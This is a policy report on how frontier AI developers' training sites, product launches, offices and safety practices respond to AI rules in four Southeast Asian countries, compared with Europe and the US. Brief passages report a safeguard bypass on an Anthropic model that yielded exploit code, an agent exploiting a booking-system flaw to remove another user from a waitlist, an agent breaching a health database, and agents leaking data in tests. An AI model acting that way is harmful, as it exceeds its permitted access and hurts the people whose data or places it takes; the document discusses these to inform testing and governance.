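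Chinese developers went to Southeast Asia to get round an American rule on chips. This meets the main test for regulatory arbitrage, because the moves followed changes in the law. There is no sign that they chose a country for its AI statute or copyright law. A Chinese laboratory training in Singapore could rely on the copyright exception there, but that would be a side benefit, and Malaysia attracted more Chinese tenants without such an exception.

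The same companies are also building an alternative at home. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance has finished pre-training its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading Chinese chips perform 55% to 75% below an H100, so matching a foreign cluster takes far more of them.

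### Which models came from the four countries

As of early December 2026, no American or Chinese frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed training a leading model, or a large part of one, in Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Vietnam. The large training sites American developers have identified are mostly in the United States, such as OpenAI's in Texas, Anthropic's with Amazon in Indiana and xAI's in Memphis. American companies' announcements in Southeast Asia are mainly about cloud services for customers.

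Chinese developers have probably done some frontier training in the region, most likely in Malaysia. The Financial Times report did not name a country, so any claim that Alibaba trained a particular model in Thailand or Singapore is a guess. Alibaba has contracts with Megaspeed, which has subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, so those are the most natural places to look.

The training documented in the region is adaptation, which takes an existing model and trains it further on local languages. Singapore's national AI programme built its SEA-LION models on Meta's Llama family and then switched to Alibaba's Qwen (Ho, 2026, *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*). One recent version starts from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory (Muhammad, 2026, *The Real Export in China's AI Boom Is the Foundation*). Adapting the model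 takes a tiny fraction of the chips that Alibaba used to train the original. An open-weight model can therefore reach Singapore's public sector without its developer training anything there.

The February deadline will show how far American law determines where Chinese companies train. Nvidia has already told partners in the region that it is temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Garcia Herrero suggests watching chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases and American licences for Chinese tenants. If Chinese tenants leave and rents fall, American developers could take over the space cheaply, and some might then train in Southeast Asia because of a rule aimed at their Chinese competitors.

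## Where developers release products and open offices

A training cluster is hard to move, but a developer can add a country to its service or drop one in a day. Each company lists the places where people may open an account and usually blocks users whose IP address or phone number comes from elsewhere. If Southeast Asian rules mattered to frontier developers, we would expect products to arrive later in the stricter countries or be withdrawn after a new law takes effect.

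### When products arrived

These are the dates that the developers announced, or the latest date by which a product was available.

| Product | Singapore | Indonesia | Thailand | Vietnam | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Nov 2022 | Nov 2022 | Nov 2022 | Nov 2023 | Nov 2022; Italy lost it for four weeks in April 2023 |
| Bard, now Gemini (Google) | May 2023 | May 2023 | May 2023 | May 2023 | July 2023 |
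| Claude chatbot (Anthropic) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Later; listed by April 2026 | May 2024 |
| Grok (xAI) | Dec 2023 | By Dec 2024 | By Dec 2024 | By Dec 2024 | May 2024 |
| Meta AI | April 2024 | From Oct 2024 | From Oct 2024 | From Oct 2024 | March 2025 |
| Sora video generator (OpenAI) | Dec 2024 | Dec 2024 | Dec 2024 | Dec 2024 | Feb 2025 |
| DeepSeek app | Jan 2025 | Jan 2025 | Jan 2025 | Jan 2025 | Jan 2025; Italy acted against it that month |
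| ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan | Jan 2026 | Sept 2025 | Oct 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 |

Vietnam was the last of the four countries to get ChatGPT and Claude, although it had no AI law at the time. OpenAI made ChatGPT available there four months after Vietnam's first general decree on personal data took effect, so access widened as the rules became stricter.

A developer may leave a country off its availability list for many reasons. The October 2023 list of 95 countries where Claude was available, which VentureBeat reproduced, omitted Vietnam, every EU member and Canada, although Canada had no AI statute. Asked about Canada, Anthropic said only that it was working to launch there as soon as possible. Vietnam was on the list in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* in April 2026, a month after Vietnam's AI law took effect.

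Since 2024, AI developers have mostly released products in Vietnam at the same time as in Thailand and Indonesia, and sometimes before Singapore. In October 2025, OpenAI released its Sora app in Thailand, Vietnam and Taiwan, about a month after the North American launch. Singapore was not included, although its copyright law is much more favorable to developers of video generators. Vietnam was then debating a bill that would have required safety tests of some general-purpose models.

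No developer in the table appears to have withdrawn or delayed a product in Vietnam because of the AI law. This is unsurprising, because the law requires little of an ordinary chatbot and gives existing products a long time to comply. However, a company could hold back a single feature without announcing it, so small changes would not appear in the public record. The clearest case of a product becoming unavailable under local rules is Grok in Indonesia, which the government temporarily blocked.

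#### The European comparison

European regulators have delayed AI products. Google kept Bard out of the EU for two months after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had received too little information. In June 2024, the same regulator asked Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta responded by pausing the launch of Meta AI in Europe. Meta AI arrived there 11 months after it reached Singapore. When Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in 2023, OpenAI closed ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks and reopened it with an age check and a form for refusing the use of personal data in training.

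Developers have less reason to delay releases in Southeast Asia than in Europe. European data protection fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue, and the Irish regulator questions companies before they launch. Vietnam's fines are smaller, and Indonesia still has no independent authority to question companies. Developers can therefore launch first and complete the paperwork later. The European delays were temporary, so rules that change a release date may have no lasting effect on the product.

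### Prices and languages

OpenAI released ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, first in populous, lower-income markets, starting with India and then Indonesia. On 9 October 2025 it added 16 Asian countries, including Vietnam and Thailand (Carmona, 2025, *OpenAI expands ‘ChatGPT Go’ availability to 16 Asian countries*). Singapore, which is much richer, did not get the plan until the worldwide launch in January 2026.

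The company's explanation was also commercial. Newsio (2025) reported that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, called a more affordable plan "a key ask from users". Tech Edition, a technology site, ranked Vietnam among ChatGPT's five largest Asia-Pacific markets by weekly users. Competition was probably a factor too. Digital Watch's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Go to 16 new Asian markets* reported that the plan cost under US$5 a month and that Google had just launched a rival plan in more than 40 countries. Google also gave Indonesian students a free year of its paid Gemini service in 2025.

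Developers began working on local languages before the rules that might have encouraged them to. Bard supported Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese from July 2023, and Meta AI added the same languages when it expanded in late 2024. In 2024 Google and Singapore's national AI programme started a project to build better training data for the region's languages. Indonesia's draft ethics rules would ask developers to consider the country's culture, but companies already had a commercial reason to do so, because they lose customers if their chatbots write clumsy Indonesian.

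### Offices

OpenAI opened its Asian headquarters in Singapore in late 2024, and Anthropic opened an office there on 14 October 2026. Anthropic's other Asia-Pacific offices are in Japan, South Korea, India and Australia. Neither company appears to have an office in Vietnam, Thailand or Indonesia.

Dale Finlay, who runs Anthropic's business in Southeast Asia, said the company chose Singapore for its technical talent, strong research institutions and high standards of trust in AI (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Another executive cited Singapore's usage per person, which is among the highest in the world (Ang, 2026, *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October*). OpenAI's chief revenue officer named talent, trusted institutions and national ambition. None of them mentioned the copyright exception or the absence of an AI statute.

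Companies rarely admit to choosing a country for its lenient rules, so these statements are weak evidence by themselves. The jobs are better evidence. Koh counted 12 local openings at Anthropic in October, covering sales, marketing, recruitment and finance. OpenAI is committing more than S$300 million to Singapore, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's release *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026). The plan centres on a laboratory with more than 200 planned roles, mostly for engineers who help customers deploy the company's models. These engineers need to be near banks and ministries, and their work does not require a right to copy millions of books.

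Google DeepMind's Singapore laboratory may be different, because Asia News Network's *Anthropic looks to set up shop in Singapore* (2026) described laboratories there as partly meant to speed up the development of frontier models. If its researchers build training datasets in Singapore, the exception in the Copyright Act 2021 would be useful to them. But Google and Meta put their regional headquarters in Singapore years before the Act, so the city's appeal as a business hub doesn't depend on the exception.

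Singapore's voluntary approach may also matter because the government works with developers on testing models. Finlay praised the government's years of work on testing, and Anthropic's agreement with the ministry provides for technical exchanges on evaluating the safety of Anthropic's models. A government that can test models competently is a more useful partner, and its approval may reassure cautious customers. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, also led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, but Anthropic says Singapore gets no priority access to its unreleased models.

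#### Serving the other three countries from Singapore

In Thailand, Vietnam and Indonesia, developers have formed partnerships without opening offices. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Sandhya Devanathan to Lead Southeast Asia and Australia* reports that OpenAI is working with Thai start-ups and universities, and that its weekly ChatGPT users in Thailand grew by 40% in a year. OpenAI's agreement with Sea, the Singaporean owner of the online marketplace Shopee, covers e-commerce and small businesses across Southeast Asia, according to Xinhua's *Singapore-based Sea Ltd. expands AI partnership with OpenAI across Southeast Asia, Brazil*. Through Shopee's sellers, OpenAI can reach small shops in Hanoi and Jakarta.

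Developers also reach customers through cloud companies. Lim, who works for Amazon's cloud business, explains how customers can call OpenAI's GPT-6 models from Amazon's sites in Singapore, Jakarta and Thailand. The service is "global", which means Amazon may process a request in another country. A Jakarta bank that connects to a Jakarta address could still send customers' data abroad, so it would have to check the transfer rules. Lim's instructions do not mention Vietnam, where Amazon appears to have no full cloud region.

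Vietnam's localisation rules have not brought a local version of Claude either. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Singapore, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia as the Asia-Pacific options for customers who want their data stored and processed in one place. A Hanoi bank could keep its account records in Vietnam and, with a transfer dossier, send only the text of each question to Singapore, which would change the design of the bank's systems much more than Anthropic's.

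### Moving a company to Singapore

Chinese AI companies have other reasons to open in Singapore. Gunja Gargeshwari, an executive at the web-scraping company Bright Data, said that researchers at some of his Chinese customers cannot leave China without telling the government, so those companies need foreign staff to work abroad. This is one supplier's account, but Chinese companies are hiring. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reported salaries of US$150,000 to US$273,000 for people with doctorates in AI.

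A company can also move its headquarters and present itself as Singaporean. Butterfly Effect, founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched the AI agent Manus in March 2025. The company built Manus on other companies' models, including Claude, so it is not a frontier developer. That summer it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Ang says it wanted to avoid Western regulators' suspicion and raise foreign capital.

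The move seemed to work at first. Meta bought the company in late December 2025 for about US$2 billion. On 8 January China's commerce ministry said that it would examine the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). On 27 April China's planning agency issued a one-line decision that prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it, although both the buyer and the registered seller were outside China.

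Meta complied. In June, Manus's early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy the company back for US$2 billion, and Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the takeover, as *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reported. By early September, Manus's original founders were running the company independently again (TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026)).

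China could enforce its order because Manus still had ties there. Ang reports that the company's continued presence in China was enough for Beijing to claim jurisdiction, whatever its legal status in Singapore. Beijing could also put pressure on people, since founders with families and investors in China have a lot to lose by refusing. RSIS (2026), a Singapore think tank, says the question for such companies is whether their headquarters, capital and compliance teams reflect real independence. A company that had never employed anyone in China would be much safer, but it would not need to relocate.

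#### Ownership rules

American companies set their own rules about whom they serve. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not support, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese law can compel these companies to share data or help intelligence services wherever they operate. Anthropic also fears that they will use Claude's answers to train competing models (distillation).

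Tencent's Singapore subsidiary therefore cannot use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. A start-up whose Chinese founders personally own 70% through a Singapore company is a harder case. No Chinese company holds a majority, but the policy also covers other ownership structures that give control to someone in China. Manus might have lost access to Claude if it had become a joint venture majority-owned by a Chinese company.

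The rule is blunt because it also applies to companies that pose no obvious threat, such as a Chinese-owned maker of farming software in Singapore. Anthropic could reply that it cannot investigate every customer but can at least look up majority ownership. Shell companies make even ownership difficult to check. The Decoder mentions a Financial Times report that more and more Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were being used to get round controls and acquire American technology.

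For a company founded in China, the value of a Singapore headquarters depends on which rule it is trying to satisfy:

| Rule | What the rule looks at | Does a Singapore headquarters help? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's training-data exception | Where the copying takes place | Not needed; foreign companies can also copy there |
| US chip licences | Where the company and its parent have their headquarters | Not for a subsidiary; possibly if the whole group moves |
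| Anthropic's terms | Ownership and control | Not while a Chinese company owns the majority |
| China's review of foreign takeovers | In the Manus case, the company's Chinese origin and remaining ties | It did not help Manus |

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Developers can usually tell which country a user is in, but not the user's nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the only way to be sure of complying was to disable both models for everyone.

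The government never published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Amazon's researchers had reported the method, which in one case had produced code for exploiting a software vulnerability. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws, but it added a safeguard that passes such requests to an older model. The government then lifted the restrictions.

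Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days, but the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. OpenAI also had to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

The American order affected the region more than any rule the four governments have made. It removed two models from all four countries at once, and their regulators had no say in it. Indonesia's block on Grok lasted about as long but affected only one country. Nothing in Vietnam's AI law or the Thai draft could have made Anthropic keep the models running against an order from its own government.

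The order affected Singapore, a close partner of the United States, as much as everyone else. A month earlier the opposition MP Kenneth Tiong had warned that the country might lose access to frontier models. He suggested offering cloud companies good terms for building in the region in return for contractual guarantees of access, according to The Online Citizen's *Kenneth Tiong warns ESR omits critical frontier AI access risk facing Singapore* (2026). Such a guarantee would help if a company preferred other customers, but an export order would give the company an excuse for breaking the contract. Data centres built under such a deal might still help Singapore bargain with Washington.

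The government was calmer in its written answer to Tiong on 7 July. MDDI (2026) said that frontier models help with some uses, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these are a small part of demand. It planned to use several providers and to be realistic about export controls. Events in June partly support this view, because Anthropic's other models kept working. But using several American providers gives weaker protection, since the US government can restrict all of them, as OpenAI's limited release showed.

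### Models that anyone can download

No government can withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. If a Bangkok hospital runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers, Alibaba cannot cut off the hospital's access and receives none of the patients' data. The hospital becomes the provider of the assistant it runs on the model and takes on a provider's duties.

The rules on AI systems, data transfers and platform registration fall mostly on whoever runs the model. The developer could still face claims over the model itself, under copyright law or the strict liability rule in Thailand's draft law, but those arguments are untested.

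Developers in all four countries have built on such models:

- **Singapore:** The national AI programme trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch before it turned to adapting foreign ones. The series covers about a dozen languages.
- **Indonesia:** The technology group GoTo and the telecoms company Indosat released Sahabat-AI in November 2024. One version starts from a SEA-LION model, which itself starts from Google's Gemma.
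- **Thailand:** SCB 10X, part of the Siam Commercial Bank group, based its Typhoon models first on one from the French company Mistral, and later on Llama and Qwen.
- **Vietnam:** Independent developers adapted a Mistral model into Vistral, which works in Vietnamese.

Sahabat-AI is built on weights that Google released in the United States. A Singaporean team trained them further on regional languages, and the Indonesian company GoTo adapted the result for Indonesian users. Google needed no Indonesian registration, office or licence for any of this. If Sahabat-AI gave dangerous medical advice, Indonesian officials could act against GoTo, but GoTo might be unable to explain a fault that arose in Google's original training.

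These projects show what local developers chose to build on. There is no reliable count of how many people use the results, because downloaded models leave no subscription records. The best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones.

The makers of open-weight models can respond to local law through their licences. Meta's licence for Llama 4 does not let people and companies based in the European Union use its image-reading models, although Europeans may use products that others build with them. The licence has no such clause for Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Vietnam. Alibaba releases many Qwen models under the Apache licence, which has no country restrictions.

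## Whether safety norms spread through the region

In 2024, Meta withheld its first image-reading Llama models from the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation there. No frontier developer appears to have publicly cited a Southeast Asian AI law as a reason to withhold a model. Vietnam and Thailand borrowed much from Europe, but not the rules that most burden the companies training the largest models.

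People in the four countries may still benefit from the European rules, because developers usually offer much the same model everywhere. Safety practices can also spread without legislation, through voluntary guides, joint tests and agreements among scientists. Singapore has been active in all three.

### What Europe requires of model makers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The rules on models have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining companies in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

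Every maker of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, give information about it to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of free open-weight models can skip the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train a model. Meta used almost four times that for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so today's leading models are well above the line. Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, the developer must notify the Commission. It must also:

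- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and cyberattack

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and, if these are not enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. A company that signs it writes a safety framework covering four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company reports to the AI Office on each new model and generally brings in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act.

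### Borrowed categories, missing duties

None of the four countries requires a frontier developer to assess whether its model could cause a catastrophe, publish a safety framework or let outsiders test the model. Vietnam came closest with the October 2025 draft, which its National Assembly later cut back.

| | EU | Vietnam | Thailand (draft) | Singapore | Indonesia (draft ethics rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
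| Risk categories | Prohibited, high-risk, transparency duties, everything else | High, medium, low | Prohibited, high-risk, licensed, transparency duties | None in law | Tiers based on Europe's |
| Check before a high-risk system launches | Usually by the provider; sometimes by an outside body | By the provider for 40 listed systems, by an outside body for six | A decree could require notice, registration or a licence | No general check | Mostly self-assessment |
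| Must model makers assess catastrophic risk? | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No | Apparently not | No | No clear duty |
| Must they publish a safety framework? | Not under the Act; companies that signed the code may have to publish a summary | No | Apparently not | No | No clear duty |
| Can the state have the model tested? | Yes | No general power; officials can demand documents after an incident | No such power described | Only by agreement | The rules would make some algorithms open to audit |

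Vietnam and the EU have similar risk categories, but Vietnam's high-risk list covers fewer hiring and lending programs. The EU normally treats programs that screen job applicants or score people's credit as high-risk, even if a bank employee makes the final lending decision. Vietnam's list omits the hiring program and covers the lending program only if no credit officer independently approves the loan. A company selling both programs in Paris and Hanoi could need a conformity assessment only for Paris, and only after the EU's postponed deadlines arrive.

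Thailand's draft borrows the idea of prohibited and high-risk uses from the EU's AI Act but differs on enforcement. It would allow a licence to be required for any system that a decree names, a general power the EU's Act lacks, and it would cover compensation for harm, which the EU's Act leaves to other laws.

Foreign rules make up for some of the missing duties. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which people in Vietnam can also read.

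But the protection is incomplete, because the European duties concern risks to the European market and do little about the shortage of safety tests in Vietnamese or Thai. Vietnam's ministry also has no right to see the reports that the AI Office receives. Kashyap wants banks and hospitals to demand test results from their suppliers and suggests that they use the European code's documentation template, which would spread a European practice through contracts.

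### Singapore's frameworks and testing tools

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published three main governance frameworks, all voluntary. The first, from 2019 and revised in 2020, covers AI in general. The second, from May 2024, covers generative AI and has nine topics, including incident reporting, independent testing and ways to trace AI-generated content. It recommends that developers describe their models in a standard form, listing the data they used, their test results and the known risks.

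The third framework covers AI agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026) announced it in January, and IMDA updated it on 20 May, according to *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026). Its four parts are limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched*, 2026).

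Suppose a Singapore travel agency uses the Californian developer's agent to change bookings. Under the framework, the agency might give the agent access to reservations but not payroll, have an employee approve large refunds, log each action, and tell customers what the agent can do. The agency would break no law by skipping these steps. But according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, it remains legally accountable for what the agent does.

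The agentic framework is for organisations that deploy agents, including agents they buy from others, so it affects a frontier developer mainly through its customers. Banks have more reason to follow voluntary guidance than customers such as travel agencies, which have no supervisor like the Monetary Authority of Singapore. The Authority published good practices for banks' use of AI in 2024. It cannot fine a bank for departing from them, but it licenses and inspects banks, so a bank with no record of testing its AI could face closer scrutiny (Kashyap).

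#### Tools and testers

AI Verify, which IMDA launched in 2022 and later released as open-source software, lets a company check its own AI system. It combines questions about the company's procedures with technical tests, such as checks on whether a system treats groups of people differently. It sets no pass mark. The AI Verify Foundation, which manages the software, also offers Moonshot, a tool for testing language models. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reported that in 2025 the foundation and IMDA began a pilot that paired testing firms with companies already using generative AI.

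In October 2026 IMDA added a guide to testing agents before deployment. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the guide has four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. It emphasises checking an agent's actions throughout a task as well as the result. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove someone else from a waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place would have missed this.

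The foundation also accredited its first five testing firms for one year, each only for the kinds of testing in which it has shown competence. But Singapore has no law that requires companies to use them. Vietnam requires outside certification for a few systems but may lack licensed assessors. It could fill any shortage quickly by recognising Singapore's testers, although the firms would need people who work in Vietnamese.

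### Joint tests

Singapore's AI Safety Institute has two parts. IMDA handles policy and international relations, and the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University leads the technical work. The centre has a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022, according to the institute's *About Us*. The grant also pays for other research on digital trust. In 2023 Britain gave more than three times as much, £100 million, to the taskforce that became its own AI safety institute.

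The institute focuses on languages and cultures that larger institutes may neglect. It belongs to an international network of government testing bodies, which had held three joint exercises by mid-2025. Singapore led the second, in early 2025. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts, ran them on two open-weight models in ten languages, and had both people and another AI model judge the answers. The prompts covered five areas, including privacy, violent crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. The Japan AI Safety Institute and its partners have published the results. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI judge sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers.

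If an AI judge misreads a dangerous answer in a less common language, a developer that relies on automated testing will get a better score for that language than it should. The ten languages included Malay, which is close to Indonesian, but did not include Vietnamese or Thai.

*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, reports that Britain, Singapore and Japan led the third exercise, on agents. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The participants were mainly studying how to test agents, so their results do not rank models.

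Singapore and South Korea then tested whether AI agents leak data while doing ordinary office work. They used 12 realistic scenarios, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reported leaks even when nobody was trying to trick the agent. This matters to a bank because a filter against malicious prompts would not stop an assistant from copying the wrong customer into an email.

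Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia were not among the members that took part in the third exercise, but people from all three have joined Singapore's red-teaming challenges, in which volunteers try to make models misbehave. The first challenge, in late 2024, drew participants from nine Asian countries, including all four in this comparison. They tested models from Anthropic, Meta, the Canadian company Cohere and Singapore's own SEA-LION project. The 2026 challenge had participants from 14 countries, who looked for data leaks in English and regional languages. The results showed inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages.

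These exercises are the best candidate for a safety practice that began in Southeast Asia and could spread beyond the region. Singapore helped make multilingual testing a shared project of governments in Europe, Africa and Asia. However, the tests do not appear to have changed how frontier developers behave, as none seems to have credited them for a new safeguard.

#### Agreements with developers

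Singapore also works with the companies directly. In June 2026 it agreed with Microsoft to explore ways of testing frontier models (Lee, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, 2026). Its October agreement with Anthropic covers incident response as well as model evaluation (CNA, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*, 2026). At the signing, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said outside testing helps because when the company trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are" (Koh).

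That is an argument for testing before release, but Singapore has no priority access to unreleased models. In 2024, the British and American institutes tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. Singapore will probably learn more about how to evaluate models than about any particular upcoming model.

The same limit applies to incident reporting. In October K Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for national security, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. According to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026), he asked them for immediate transparency and early warning when something goes wrong. "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies", he said. He was responding to an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health database, which happened in June but became public only in September.

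Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy, Michael Sellitto, promised to share information about cyber incidents as quickly as the company responsibly can, which leaves the company to decide how quickly that is. Vietnam's law sets deadlines but probably does not cover incidents that happen entirely abroad, so neither country could count on a prompt warning about a rogue agent in California.

### The Singapore Consensus

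More than 100 experts from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their report, the Singapore Consensus, deals only with general-purpose AI and deliberately leaves out political questions, according to The Decoder. It divides the research into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

A second meeting in May 2026 updated the Singapore Consensus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because prevention had not stopped a growing number of incidents. It also called for more research on open-weight models, models that can tell when someone is testing them, and AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI.

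Contributors to the Consensus include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Few AI safety documents have contributors from both American and Chinese developers, and Singapore's good relations with both countries help explain why this one does. But the employees contributed as individuals, so no company has promised anything. The Consensus also states that it is "not a policy document".

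A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, recording its actions, and making sure that people can interrupt it. The report draws partly on what frontier developers said about their own practices. The practices therefore spread mostly from the developers to Singapore, which can pass them on to businesses that use agents. This could improve safety, because a business such as a travel agency would not work out these rules by itself, but it does little to change the developers' own behaviour.

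According to Casper and Mindermann's report, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so research into better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. Voluntary exchange is weakest at supplying those reasons.

The contributors include many people from government, universities and companies in Singapore, but apparently none from those in Vietnam, Thailand or Indonesia.

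### ASEAN's guides

ASEAN published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and a supplement on generative AI a year later (Fong, 2026, *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*). Both are voluntary. The 2024 guide has seven principles, including transparency, fairness and security, and gives companies practical advice on internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations, and communication with the people affected. Wang (2024), in *Southeast Asia artificial intelligence governance guide in formation*, contrasts the guide's emphasis on innovation and cultural differences with the EU AI Act's approach.

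Those four areas match Singapore's 2020 framework, and the supplement's nine topics match Singapore's 2024 framework on generative AI. This is the clearest case of norms spreading within the region. Singapore wrote a framework for its own companies, and within a few years all of ASEAN had endorsed a version of it.

It is harder to show that the guides changed national policy. Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act* lists Thai guidelines on AI ethics and generative AI, Indonesian circular letters that set out national principles, and guidance for banks from Indonesia's financial regulator. These fit the ASEAN guides. But Indonesia's communications ministry issued its circular on AI ethics in December 2023, two months before the ASEAN guide. Indonesian and ASEAN officials were probably drawing on the same international principles. Vietnam went further than the guide recommends by passing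 a binding law.

Studies of the guides repeatedly identify two weaknesses. Smerchuar argues in *Emerging Ethical AI Governance in Southeast Asia through Global and Regional Frameworks* that voluntary guidance cannot ensure consistent implementation and that the region needs stronger institutions. The Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* accepts that flexibility suits countries with little in common, but finds that it has drawbacks.

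ASEAN has since adopted a roadmap on responsible AI for 2025 to 2030, and its leaders backed a regional AI safety network in October 2025. The network appears to have published no test results so far.

The Digital Economy Framework Agreement could matter more because it is binding. ASEAN ministers signed it on 14 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) reports that it takes effect 180 days after signing, which would be mid-May 2027. It covers AI governance and data flows, and in GovInsider's *Can ASEAN unify its AI governance?* an ASEAN official described it as "the rule-setting architecture" for a coordinated approach. But its main purpose is trade, so it is more likely to make national rules compatible than to add safety duties for model makers.

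Singapore, the next chair of ASEAN, says its plans centre on shared AI tools for businesses and easier use of data across borders (Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). For safety rules it has looked beyond ASEAN. In September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that countries should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, a broad treaty like the one on climate change (Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

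### Does the region only take other people's rules?

Singapore law scholar Han-Wei Liu disputes the common picture of Southeast Asia as a "rule-taker" that absorbs standards from Europe, America or China. In the abstract that Solum reproduces, Liu describes a two-level order. The ASEAN guides form a voluntary floor that largely agrees with OECD and United Nations principles. Above that floor, national rules differ sharply in scope, liability and institutions. Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia also use their AI legislation to develop local industry. Liu concludes that the "ASEAN Way", in which members agree on shared principles and keep control of their own laws, is working largely as its members intended.

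The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge supports part of this argument. It finds that what a rule does matters more than its form, so countries can cooperate without adopting a single model.

Critics put more weight on capacity, arguing that governments borrow European mechanisms such as risk tiers and conformity assessments without the staff or money to make them work. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) describes a "deepening governance gap" in the region. Trajano (2025) wants more binding rules, but only after an assessment of which countries are technologically ready to enforce them, with Singapore as a possible benchmark.

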